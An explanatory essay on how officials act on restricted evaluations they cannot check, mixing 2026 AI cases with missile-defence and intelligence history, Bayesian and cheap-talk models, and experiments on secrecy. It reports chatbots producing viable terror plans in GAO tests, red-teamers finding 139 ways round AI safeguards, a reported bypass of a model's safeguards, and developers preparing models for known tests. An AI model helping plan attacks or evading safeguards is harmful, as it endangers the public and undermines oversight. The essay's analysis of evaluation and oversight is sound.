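# How decision-makers act on restricted evaluations they cannot audit

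## What a restricted evaluation is and who has to act on one

Governments, legislatures and companies regularly have to act on assessments they cannot check. Suppose an AI company tells the head of a national cyber agency on Monday that its newest model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software well enough to threaten hospitals and power grids. The company will neither let her staff run the model nor share its tests. By Friday she must decide whether to order emergency repairs across the public sector, which would be expensive and disrupt services, or wait for more information.

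Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, was close to this position in the spring of 2026. The AI company Anthropic had built a model called Mythos Preview and kept it from public release because it feared the damage the model could do by exploiting security flaws, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). Officials from eight European cyber agencies spoke to the news outlet POLITICO about the model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, only the BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

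A restricted evaluation is an assessment whose results, methods, criteria or object are not visible to some of the people who must act on it. The evaluator is the person or body that made the assessment, such as an intelligence agency, a weapons test office, an AI institute, an auditor or a company's own team. The decision-maker is the person or body that must choose whether to act on the assessment but cannot repeat it. Uptake is how much the assessment changes what the decision-maker believes or does. Belief and action don't always match, since a minister may believe a warning and do nothing, or doubt it and take precautions anyway.

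An evaluation can be restricted for some readers and open to others. In January 2022, the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently judges whether new weapons work, issued its annual report in two editions for the first time, one public and one restricted. The restricted edition contained "controlled unclassified information" and went only to Congress and the Defense Department (Breaking Defense, 2022).

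This kind of access still does not let a decision-maker audit an evaluation. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models in separate classified sessions, which Anews describes as among the first such briefings on the models' cyber threats. A briefing gives listeners conclusions but not the means to repeat the tests. Decision-makers may also lack expertise. The introduction to the CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014), a guide to fifty years of articles on relations between analysts and officials, notes that many policymakers serve limited terms and arrive with little or no background in intelligence. A security clearance would let them see more, but they would still depend on the evaluator to explain what it meant.

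### What can be withheld

Evaluators can withhold four different things, and a decision-maker loses something different with each.

The BSI did not have the system that was tested. Without it, no outsider can repeat the evaluation, however much the evaluator publishes about its procedure. The law may still allow a decision-maker to act. The law firm CMS writes in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the EU's AI Act seems to let the European Commission designate a model as a systemic risk without having evaluated it.

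Missile defence is a clear case of an evaluation with a hidden method. In June 2002 a reporter asked General Ronald Kadish, head of the US Missile Defense Agency, about a decision to stop discussing the countermeasures in its flight tests and to release little afterwards beyond whether the interceptor had hit (Department of Defense, *Lt. Gen Kadish Special Briefing on Missile Defense*, 2002). Countermeasures are decoys and similar devices meant to draw the interceptor away from the warhead. Hitting a lone warhead is far easier than picking one out of a crowd of decoys, so an outsider who knows only that the interceptor hit learns little. Readers of an intelligence estimate that rests on an unnamed agent face the same problem, because they cannot judge how anyone came to know what it claims.

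Sometimes people know an evaluation's method and which systems it tested, but not its results. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in a programme run by NIST, the US standards institute, using NIST's published framework. They found 139 new ways round the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, but NIST never published the completed report.

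Finally, an evaluator can withhold the criterion for passing. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework under which AI companies submit their most advanced models for government review before release. A month later it had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not know what standard the government was asking companies to meet (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The government also uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have advanced cyber capabilities. An official who hears that a model "went through review" but doesn't know the criterion cannot tell whether she should be less worried, or by how much.

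### Why evaluators restrict, and what else a restriction can cover

Each of the usual reasons for restricting an evaluation is sometimes valid, but any of them can also help someone who has made a mistake or has something to sell.

The standard reason for restriction in intelligence is to protect sources and methods. If an agency reveals how it learned something, it may lose the agent or the intercept that produced the knowledge. But the same secrecy also protects bad sources from questions. American law limits such secrecy. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs classification, begins with the public's claim to know what its government does, then turns to the need for confidentiality. Section 1.7 forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. The Steady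 State's *An Open Letter to Current Federal National Security Employees Regarding Classification* stresses a companion clause under which people are encouraged and expected to challenge classifications they believe improper. But that clause addresses authorised holders of the information, so it gives little help to someone who suspects an error in a document she has never seen.

A second reason to restrict an evaluation is to stop dangerous details from spreading. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, covertly tested whether four chatbots would help plan a terrorist attack. It gave two a bombing scenario and the other two an attack on the electrical grid. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that all four supplied usable information in under 12 hours. When GAO released its findings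 in November, it concealed which chatbot had produced which result. It also withheld the prompts and techniques because disclosure could help others reproduce the experiments, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

That is hard to dispute, but reproducing an experiment is also how others check whether it was sound. Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail it could share so that the company could reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators contributed. GAO pointed to its account of its methodology, and it agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and could not compare the platforms, according to MeriTalk's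 *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Nothing suggests that GAO was hiding a serious mistake, but a reader without the prompts cannot check whether OpenAI's complaint is right.

Commercial secrecy is the third reason. A developer will not want rivals to learn how its model works, and an evaluator that needs the developer's cooperation will usually respect this. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), said it aimed to publish only a selection of its results, with limits on proprietary, sensitive and security-related information. But the same paragraph can contain both a trade secret and an unflattering result. Under the White House framework, neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's results, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the review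 of his company's Astra model had been "productive", CBS News reports, but a company whose review had gone badly could have said nothing.

The remaining reason is to keep information from an adversary. Kadish defended the secrecy over decoys in Aviation Week's *Kadish defends decision to classify countermeasures*, arguing that a possible enemy could use the details to defeat the system. AISI keeps its methodology confidential for a similar reason, "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed", since a developer who knows the test can prepare a model for it.

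In American weapons testing, this reason can be hard to tell from self-protection. In 2004 two members of Congress, Henry Waxman and John Tierney, wrote to ask the Defense Department why it had retroactively classified 50 recommendations that were highly critical of missile defence testing, according to the Committee on Government Reform's *National Missile Defense*. The committee had obtained the report containing them in 2001, and by the time of the letter the press had covered it widely and several websites had posted it. Classification that late keeps very little from an adversary, though it does make the criticism more awkward to discuss.

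The two editions of the DOT&E report are a harder case. The office's acting head said in 2021 that some of the unclassified information should not reach adversaries, and that the armed services would determine what counted as controlled for each weapon. The organisations that buy and field the weapons therefore had the final say over which findings about them the public could read. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, then obtained the restricted edition, so outsiders could see what had been withheld. Breaking Defense found little in the section on the F-35 fighter that would surprise people who followed the programme closely. Inside Defense highlighted the group's finding that on average only 61 per cent of the fleet was available, below the Pentagon's own target. That figure would be useful to an enemy planner, but it is also the sort that embarrasses a programme office,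 and readers cannot tell from the document which consideration moved the person who marked it.

After complaints from Congress, DOT&E went back to a single public report (Breaking Defense, 2023). On 30 July 2026, it restricted 25 years of its annual reports. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), while Senator Elizabeth Warren charged that hiding malfunctions could lead to service members' deaths. The Pentagon's argument has some merit, since facts that are harmless individually can be revealing together, but its conduct fits the argument poorly. A critic quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* says the department removed only the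 pages linking to the reports, and that many reports still opened for anyone with the right address.

### What a decision-maker can still examine

A decision-maker who cannot check an evaluation can still check other things, most obviously the evaluator's record. An evaluator that has often been right earns prior trust, which is how reliable the decision-maker considers it before seeing the new report. (Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, formalises this idea.) New evaluators, such as the AI institutes, have little record to check. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute described its field as a nascent science with virtually no established standards, and it offered its feedback without any warranty of accuracy. An older evaluator may compile its own record. Kadish told Congress in 2002 that the missile programme had an 88 per cent success rate in the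 "endgame", the last moments before interception, counting tests back to 1983. The Arms Control Association's *Debunking the Missile Defense Agency’s 'Endgame Success' Argument* replied that the count misrepresented past tests, and that the new secrecy would make later claims nearly impossible for independent analysts to check.

The decision-maker can next ask who gains if she believes the report and who gains if she does not. After the GAO tests, OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model and announced more refusals and safer answers. That may well be true, but OpenAI ran the exercise itself and stood to gain from the result, and IBTimes UK notes that GAO's report did not independently verify it. A party with an interest in a claim would probably make it whether or not it was true, so the claim is weaker evidence for the decision-maker.

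She can also trace how the report reached her, since people who pass a report along drop caveats and state guesses with more confidence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models, including Fable 5, over a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal account that the concern had passed from Amazon's chief executive to the White House before Commerce acted. Some chains lead back to a single person whom nobody can question. The public learned that a Mythos model had found weaknesses in highly secure government systems from one official, who spoke to the Associated Press on condition of anonymity. KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* carried the story.

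Finally, corroboration is support from a second source whose errors are independent of the first's. Two agencies that rely on the same informant do not corroborate each other. Even real corroboration may cover only part of a claim. GAO took the chatbots' plans to outside experts, who confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. This is good support for the finding that the plans were largely viable, but it does not answer OpenAI's question about how much of each plan had come from the chatbot.

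### The two errors

A decision-maker in this position can err by acting on a false report or by ignoring a true one. Waiting for more information still risks the second error, because if the report is true, the danger goes unaddressed during the delay.

Both errors can do serious harm. Anthropic met the June order by disabling the two models for all its customers, but it denied that a narrow flaw justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people had access to. If the company was right, though it was hardly a neutral judge, many users and several allied governments lost a useful tool unnecessarily. The classic American example of the opposite error is the M16 rifle. In its rush to equip troops in Vietnam, the military sent them the rifle with known jamming and ammunition problems, and soldiers died with jammed rifles in their hands. In an interview with Responsible Statecraft,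 Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight traced the creation of DOT&E in 1983 to those deaths.

With evidence of a given quality, an official who demands more proof before acting will shut down fewer harmless systems but ignore more true warnings. She can reduce both errors at once only with better information, which the restriction makes harder to get. Experience will not reliably teach her how much proof to demand, because when she heeds a true warning and the precautions work, no disaster follows, and this can look the same as if the warning had been false.

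### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have had to study how leaders act on secret intelligence indirectly, because they cannot randomly assign presidents to trust or distrust their intelligence services. Theorists build formal models of what a rational decision-maker would do with a report she cannot check. The logic of these models is exact, but people may not behave that way. Experimenters can isolate the effect of secrecy by hiding a source from some subjects and not from others, though volunteers with little at stake may not act as a head of government would. Historians and official inquiries study the real decision-makers, but they work from the files that governments have opened, and inquiries usually begin after something has gone badly wrong. Cases in which a leader rightly trusted or rightly dismissed a secret report are therefore probably under-represented.

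Practitioners have also written a good deal. Former policymakers and intelligence analysts wrote nearly all the articles collected in the CIA guide. They know the relationship from the inside, but they also have reputations to protect. Studies of organisations that depend on specialists, the AI disputes of 2026, and trials of ways to make evaluators more credible add evidence from other settings, though each has gaps. Reading all this together is useful for the same reason that corroboration is useful to an official. The methods fail in different ways, so a pattern that appears in both a controlled experiment and the archives is less likely to result from either method's weaknesses.

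## Formal models of reports that cannot be checked

### Belief and the threshold for acting

To decide by Friday, the head of the cyber agency has to estimate how probable the danger is, given what the company has told her, and how probable it would need to be for emergency repairs to be worth their cost.

The question of cost is simpler. Let C be the cost of acting and L the loss that acting averts if the danger is real. If she orders the repairs, she pays C whatever the truth turns out to be. If she waits, she loses L with probability p, so waiting costs her pL on average. Acting is cheaper whenever p is above

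p* = C/L

which is the action threshold. Suppose the repairs cost a fifth of the damage they would prevent. Then p* is 20 per cent, and she should order them at 25 per cent even though there is probably no danger. An official who refuses to act until she is convinced has in effect set her threshold close to 100 per cent, which makes sense only if the precaution costs about as much as the disaster.

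For the probability itself she needs Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if its claim is true than if it is false. A decision-maker with a prior of 10 per cent starts at odds of 1 to 9, so a report with a ratio of 9 would bring her to even odds.

When she cannot check the report, the likelihood ratio depends on how much she trusts the source. In a simple model, the source has probability r of reporting danger when and only when there is danger. Otherwise it reports danger regardless, perhaps because the test is broken or because someone gains from the alarm. She is then certain to hear a warning if the danger is real, and hears one with probability 1 − r if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − r). If r is 0.8, the ratio is 5, the odds become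 5 to 9, and the probability of danger rises from 10 to about 36 per cent, so she should act. If r is 0.5, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises only to about 18 per cent, so she should not. She should act on a warning only if r is above about 0.56.

That formula does not include the content of the warning. The ratio would stay at 2 even if the company described the danger in far more frightening detail, because a source that raises the alarm whether or not there is danger could supply the details too. Better private testing does not help much either. Even if the company's tests were perfect, the official would have only the company's word for the results, and her doubt about that word limits the effect of any report. An evaluator that has reached this limit gains more from becoming easier to trust than from testing more thoroughly.

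An alarming report may change her estimate of the loss as well as of its probability. If the company persuades her that the damage would be ten times greater, her threshold falls from 20 to 2 per cent, and her prior alone then justifies the repairs. An evaluator that wants her to act can therefore get its way by exaggerating the loss, so she should treat the claimed loss with the same doubt as the rest of the report.

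Her decision also depends on how she thinks the source fails. If an unreliable source reports danger at random, half the time, the ratio becomes (1 + r)/(1 − r). Trust of 0.5 then gives a ratio of 3 and a probability of 25 per cent, which is enough to act on. Two officials could agree that a source has an even chance of being reliable and still reach opposite decisions, because one thinks an unreliable source guesses and the other thinks it always raises the alarm.

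Partial measures are also usually available. Suppose she could repair only the hospitals, at a quarter of the full cost, and avert half the loss. The threshold for these repairs is 10 per cent. Even the source she half trusts brings her estimate to 18 per cent, which is enough to justify them.

Bayes' rule also applies when no warning comes. Imagine 100 situations like hers, with r at 0.8. The danger is real in 10 of them, and the source reports all 10. In the other 90 it raises 18 false alarms. She therefore gets 28 warnings, 10 of them true, and 72 cases with no warning and no danger. Her belief rises to 36 per cent in the 28 cases and falls to zero in the 72, so its average stays at 10 per cent. Overcoming Bias' *Calibrate Your Ad Response* applies this general result to car advertisements: a viewer who expects adverts to make him like a car more is biased, and should adjust until he expects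 no change on average. An official can use the result to check her own habits. If an agency's warnings always leave her more worried and its quiet months never leave her less worried, she is making a mistake.

### Corroboration and shared origin

Suppose a second agency, which she trusts equally, now reports the same danger. If its errors are independent of the first agency's, she multiplies the two ratios of 5 to get 25. The odds become 25 to 9, and the probability rises to about 74 per cent.

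But if both agencies got the story from one hidden informant, both would repeat what he told them whether or not it was true. The second report would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and she should stay at 36 per cent. Ten more agencies repeating him would not change that. Matching details make the reports look convincing, but they are no help because she would see them whether or not the story was true.

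Often she will not know whether the sources are separate. If she thinks there is an even chance that the second agency is merely repeating the first, the second report has a ratio of about 1.7, and the probability rises to 48 per cent. Her uncertainty about the origin removes more than half the gain from corroboration. Such uncertainty is common because an agency that hides its informant's name also hides the fact that another agency relies on him. An informant code-named Curveball later became the standard example of how much official confidence can rest on one man. Someone with access to both files could tell her whether the reports come from the same person without revealing his name.

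### Costless messages from an interested adviser

The model so far treats trust as a fixed number. But evaluators have aims of their own, and an official who knows those aims can work out how far to believe them. The standard analysis is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which studies what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff and that the receiver cannot verify. Restricted evaluations are often close to cheap talk.

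MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) sets out the usual textbook model, in which the truth is a number θ. Let θ be the severity of a danger, from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The evaluator observes θ and sends a message to the official, who then chooses a response a. The official wants the response to match the severity, so her loss is (a − θ)². The evaluator wants a response that is stronger by b, so its loss is (a − θ − b)². Both know b.

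If the evaluator has a small bias, b = 1/20, and the official believes whatever number she hears, the evaluator will report a true severity of 0.50 as 0.55 to get the response it wants. Once she expects this, she subtracts 0.05. The evaluator anticipates the subtraction and adds 0.10 instead, and so on. No system of reporting exact numbers is stable, even though the two sides want almost the same thing.

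A system of rough grades is stable. When b is 1/20, the evaluator can credibly use at most three grades, with cuts at severities of 0.133 and 0.467. The official responds to each grade with the midpoint of its interval, which is about 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. An evaluator that observes a severity of exactly 0.133 would like a response of 0.183, halfway between the two lowest responses, so it is indifferent between the low and middle grades. Just below the cut it prefers the low grade and just above it the middle one, so it has no reason to lie. The same holds at 0.467 for the middle and high grades.

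Each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b, here 0.2. Four intervals would need a total length of at least 1.2, but the scale has length 1. As b grows, the number of possible grades falls, and once b reaches 1/4 the evaluator can communicate nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, every equilibrium (a pattern of reporting and response that neither side could improve on by changing alone) takes this form. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it, but the theorem itself was right.

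The grades are least precise at the high end, where the official would most like precision. The top grade runs from 0.467 to 1, more than half the scale, because an evaluator that leans towards strong responses has the most room to exaggerate there. In the model, the evaluator says only "severe" because a finer statement would not be credible, though a decision-maker may put this down to laziness or secrecy. Even rough grades remove about four-fifths of the official's expected squared error in this example.

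There is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the official ignores the messages and the evaluator, knowing this, puts nothing useful into them. Babbling is the best the two sides can do if their interests are directly opposed. Close interests make better outcomes possible, but the basic model does not guarantee them. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the full theorem, which is that if the largest possible number of intervals is N, there is also an equilibrium with each smaller number. An agency and a ministry could therefore be stuck ignoring each other when both would gain from talking. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) show that under certain conditions learning leads the players to an informative equilibrium. But learning needs feedback, and an official who heeds a warning often never finds out whether it was true.

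These models assume that the evaluator already has its information, but real evaluators have to acquire theirs at a cost. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) includes that cost in its model. The adviser chooses what to investigate and then passes on everything she learns, so the distortion comes from her choice of what to investigate. If evaluators behave like this, an official who suspects bias should spend less time asking whether they reported their results faithfully and more time asking which tests they chose not to run.

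### When a biased adviser is worth hearing

Calvert's 1985 model of political advice gives a reason to doubt that the official should look for neutral advisers. Suppose a lenient evaluator passes 95 per cent of safe systems and 60 per cent of dangerous ones. A "fail" is then eight times as likely for a dangerous system (40 per cent) as for a safe one (5 per cent), so it raises the probability that a system is dangerous from a prior of 10 per cent to 47 per cent. A "pass" is much less informative, lowering the probability only to about 6.6 per cent.

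An even-handed evaluator correctly judges 80 per cent of safe systems and 80 per cent of dangerous ones. Its "fail" has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the official's estimate of the probability of danger to 31 per cent. If her threshold for acting is 20 per cent, a "fail" from either evaluator will make her act, and the even-handed one is slightly more useful because it catches twice as many dangerous systems. If precautions are expensive and her threshold is 40 per cent, a "fail" from the lenient evaluator still makes her act, but the even-handed one is useless to her because nothing it reports can change her decision.

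Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. An adviser who nearly always favours intervention can alert a leader to the harm in a proposed intervention by opposing it. A neutral adviser's opposition would be less surprising. Myers thinks this is especially useful to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes.

Calvert also concluded that, under some reasonable conditions, a rational decision-maker should deliberately consult advisers who lean her way, a habit that psychologists tend to treat as a defect. A hawkish president might surround himself with hawks because an objection from them would be especially informative. This works only if the hawks sometimes object. An adviser who approves everything provides no information, because his approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and he never objects.

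Leaders can also bias the information they receive. *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009) models how a policymaker's bias affects her information, reversing the usual worry that biased information produces biased decisions. In equilibrium, the information given to a sufficiently biased policymaker takes on her bias. This is close to what writers on intelligence call politicisation, the bending of an assessment towards what leaders want. In Calvert's model, the leader benefits from a biased adviser whose habits she knows and did not cause. If her own preferences produce the bias, she becomes less likely to hear an objection as her need for one grows.

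### What silence reveals

In cheap talk models, an evaluator can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts these with models, introduced by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in separate 1981 papers, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In the basic models of this second kind, the evaluator ends up disclosing everything, because the decision-maker assumes the worst about whatever is withheld.

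Suppose a developer tests its model and gets a safety score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the safest and each score is equally likely. It can publish the score, which anyone can verify, or stay silent. If readers treat silence as an average score of 3, developers with a 4 or a 5 will publish. The silent developers then have scores of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a developer with a 3 does better to publish. That leaves scores of 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a developer with a 2 publishes as well. Readers can then treat silence as a 1. Developers with scores above 1 publish without being compelled, because readers would otherwise assume their scores were lower.

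Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, observed that most theories of disclosure had reached this conclusion wherever credible announcements were possible. Yet company managers still withhold a good deal, including forecasts whose release would not obviously hurt the business. A year earlier, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye had proposed that managers can do this because investors do not know whether a silent manager has anything to disclose, and so cannot conclude that the manager is hiding something.

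If half of all developers have an innocent reason for silence, such as having no result yet or being under orders not to publish, many silent developers have good scores, and readers treat a silent developer as if it had scored about 2.6. A developer with a 3 still publishes, but one with a 1 or a 2 does better by staying silent. If only one developer in ten has an innocent reason, readers treat silence as a score of about 1.7, and only developers with a 1 gain by staying silent.

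A review under the White House framework can stay entirely secret, which gives developers an excuse for silence. An outsider who hears nothing about a model cannot tell whether its review went badly, was simply kept confidential, or never took place. Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that disclosures could be verified, and secrecy prevents that too. When Sam Altman described his company's review as "productive", nobody outside could verify it, so his remark was cheap talk in Crawford and Sobel's sense. A blanket rule of silence is hardest on the developers with the best results, because they can no longer set themselves apart.

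A narrower rule would let the official infer more from a developer's silence. If evaluators had to publish whether a test took place and whether its result was classified, the official would still not see the result, but fewer developers could explain their silence by claiming that there was no test or that the result was classified.

### Reputation and herding

Evaluators and officials usually deal with each other more than once, which may give an evaluator a reason to be honest now so that it keeps its influence later. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modeled this incentive when the official is unsure of an adviser's motives. The adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and even one who means harm may do so for a while. Such an adviser can later use that credibility to mislead, and Sobel describes when it benefits from doing so. A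 long record of accuracy on minor matters is therefore weaker support for a report on a major one than it looks, if the evaluator could have been building credibility in order to mislead when it mattered.

Sobel assumed that the honest adviser always tells the truth. Morris (2001) dropped that assumption in *Political Correctness*. In his model, an official makes two decisions in turn, and each time the chance of danger is one half. Her adviser receives a signal that is right with probability γ. With probability λ the adviser is honest and wants what she wants. Otherwise he is an alarmist who always wants the strongest possible response.

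On the last occasion nobody has a reputation left to protect, so an honest adviser reports his signal and an alarmist always warns. After a warning, Bayes' rule puts the probability of danger at

(1 − λ + λγ)/(2 − λ)

If γ is 0.75, a warning from an adviser the official fully trusts raises her probability estimate from 50 to 75 per cent, while one from an adviser she half trusts raises it only to 58 per cent. An honest adviser therefore wants to be trusted by then, simply so that his advice will influence her more.

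On the first occasion, with λ at 0.5 and the two decisions equally important, the alarmist warns every time. If the honest adviser warns correctly, the official's trust in him falls from 50 to 43 per cent, because alarmists warn in every dangerous case and honest advisers in only three-quarters of them. If he warns and is wrong, it falls to 20 per cent. If he gives the all-clear, she becomes certain that he is honest, whatever happens afterwards. An honest adviser therefore has a reason to suppress true warnings. Morris's examples include a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to look soft on communism.

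With these numbers, the adviser still tells the truth unless the later decision matters about twelve times as much as the present one. Morris proves that if the future is important enough, the adviser's first report conveys no information, because the official knows the adviser is tempted to lie and stops believing him. Most of the damage therefore falls on small decisions, which is somewhat reassuring, although an early sign of a large danger can look like a small matter.

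Concern for reputation also has benefits in the model. An alarmist may hold back a false warning to protect his standing, and the official learns more about which kind of adviser she has. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm from losing honest warnings, depending on the model's parameters. The result also requires that the suspected bias run in one known direction and that nobody can verify the adviser's information later. If the bad adviser is instead a saboteur who wants the opposite of whatever is right, honesty does not hurt the good adviser's reputation. If the adviser could eventually prove what he had seen, concern for his reputation would encourage him to tell the truth. This is an argument for opening restricted evaluations after the decision, even if nobody can open them before it.

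An adviser may worry about seeming incompetent as well as seeming biased. In an earlier version of the paper, Morris (1997) considers a capable scientist who observes something very surprising. Poor scientists report surprising findings more often than good ones, so she may do better to build a record of conservative findings before she reveals the surprising one. Morris also summarises a related argument made by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein in 1990, that managers who want to look clever have a reason to say what others expect.

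Several intelligence agencies often assess the same question and can see one another's answers. *Intelligence Failures* (Garicano and Posner, 2005) uses organisational economics to analyse the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken belief that Iraq had kept its banned weapons. An agency that dissents and proves wrong looks more foolish than one that errs along with all the others, so agencies with doubts may go along with the rest.

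Agencies can also herd without caring about their reputations. Suppose that each has private evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time, and that the odds start even. Two agencies have already reported danger based on their own evidence. The third has evidence of safety, but if it weighs the earlier reports properly, it will still put the probability of danger at 70 per cent and report danger. It would have reported danger whatever its own evidence was, so its report adds no information, and neither do the reports of later agencies. An official who sees six agencies agree may have the evidence of only two. She would learn more if each agency recorded its view before seeing the others'.

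Dividing the evidence among several advisers does not always help either. Feddersen and Gradwohl's *Decentralized Advice* studies senders who each hold one of several related pieces of information. Their cheap talk conveys nothing when they report to a single receiver, but it can convey everything when there are several receivers. The paper applies this result to the transparency of advisory committees. The result depends on the paper's set-up, but it suggests that the size of the audience can affect how much advisers reveal.

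### How far the assumptions hold

These models assume that the official knows what her adviser wants, but often she does not. Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview could be equivalent to a rare "fail" from a lenient evaluator if the company loses sales by calling its own product dangerous. But the company may also gain from being known for powerful models, in which case it might give the warning whether or not it was true. An official might think these two possibilities equally likely, and assume that a company that would lose sales gives warnings at the same rates as the lenient evaluator gives a "fail". The warning's likelihood ratio then falls from 8 to about 1.3, and the probability of danger falls from 47 to 13 per cent.

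In a model by Lahr and Winkelmann (2019), doubt of this kind reduces the benefit of having specialists. When the doubt is large enough, the best remaining method is a form of majority vote, which ignores differences in how much people know. A warning can even backfire. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, began from studies in which negative information about a candidate strengthened voters' good opinion of him. Other researchers had sometimes attributed this to motivated reasoning, but Cohen and colleagues describe scenarios in which a rational voter who suspects the source would react the same way. In the terms used here, the source has a ratio below 1 if she thinks it is more likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger than when there is.

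The models of advice also usually assume a common prior, meaning that everyone starts with the same probabilities, but officials start with different ones. The official who began at 10 per cent orders the repairs after receiving the report with a ratio of 5. A colleague who began at 1 per cent reaches only about 5 per cent after the same report, well below the threshold, and does nothing. Both have reasoned correctly from their starting probabilities. An observer therefore cannot conclude that a leader neglected a warning just because she did not act on it.

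Finally, the models assume that the decision-maker updates correctly. How people actually weigh advice is a question for experiments, and Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) survey many that grew out of cheap-talk theory. But even a careful official can go wrong by discounting the same report twice. Of the 28 warnings in the earlier example of 100 situations, only 8 came from a source that was tracking the truth, and the other 20 would have come regardless. After a warning, her trust in the source should therefore fall from 80 to 29 per cent. The 36 per cent probability of danger already includes that fall. If she marks the source down to 29 per cent because the claim was surprising, and then recalculates the danger from her original prior, she will get 13 per cent and wait when she should have ordered the repairs.

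## Experiments on secrecy, advice and stated confidence

If the head of the cyber agency follows Bayes' rule, she updates her belief after reading a report as much as the report's likelihood ratio warrants. Experimenters can test whether people do this by changing one feature of a report, such as a "secret" label or the grade of its source, and keeping the rest the same.

### The secrecy heuristic

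Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, proposed that people judging foreign policy use a heuristic, or rule of thumb, that secret information is probably good. In the first of their three experiments, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information.

The second experiment used two real American policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, which advises the president. The papers took opposite sides on whether the United States should step in to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The experimenters chose at random which paper to describe as formerly classified and which as always public. Most readers thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned, according to *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the experimenters'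 own article in The New York Times. Because either paper could carry the label, a difference in their quality cannot explain the result.

The third experiment used a 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Some readers were told that the memo had been secret and for the council's exclusive use, while others were told that it had always been public. Those who believed it had been secret rated it as more useful, important and accurate. They also thought the council had acted more wisely in relying on it.

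The effect seems to be small. In the second experiment in Richey's (2013) *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, participants gave secret information an average quality rating of 7.46 and public information 6.93, on a scale from 1 to 11. The difference is about 5 per cent of the scale. Richey told a reader that it was significant at the 5 per cent level with a p-value of 0.24, which is contradictory, so she probably meant 0.024. She also reports a correlation of 0.41 (p = 0.003) between people's ratings of the information and of the decision. A sample of about 50 people would give those figures. If the samples were that small, the true effect could be much larger or smaller than half a point.

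Half a point would rarely change a decision, because the label matters only to someone already close to acting. Suppose the label raised the official's trust in a source by a similar fraction, from 0.50 to 0.55. In the simple model of the previous section, her estimate of the danger would rise from 18 per cent to just under her threshold of 20, so she still would not act.

It is also unclear whether the readers made a mistake. In the comments under Richey's article, a commenter signing himself Dick Heuer objected that preferring secret information is a bias only if secret information is no more likely to be correct. Another commenter answered that the readers had seen identical information under both labels. But that reply isn't enough, because a reader who cannot check a memo's claims may reasonably treat the label as evidence about them. If secret reports are right more often than public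 ones, she should rate them higher. The experiments show that the label affects people's judgments, but showing that it affects them too much would require comparing how often secret and public reports turn out to be true.

Practitioners disagree about what that comparison would find. Mercado (2005), in *Reexamining the Distinction Between Open Information and Secrets*, published in a CIA journal, complained that too many policymakers and intelligence officers assume covertly acquired information is superior. He thought open sources often equal or surpass it on terrorism and weapons proliferation. This is one practitioner's judgment, which he uses to argue for spending more effort on open sources.

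The label also becomes a worse guide as officials use it more freely. When the Pentagon belatedly classified the 50 missile defence recommendations, for example, the label gave no indication of how the information had been obtained or how good it was.

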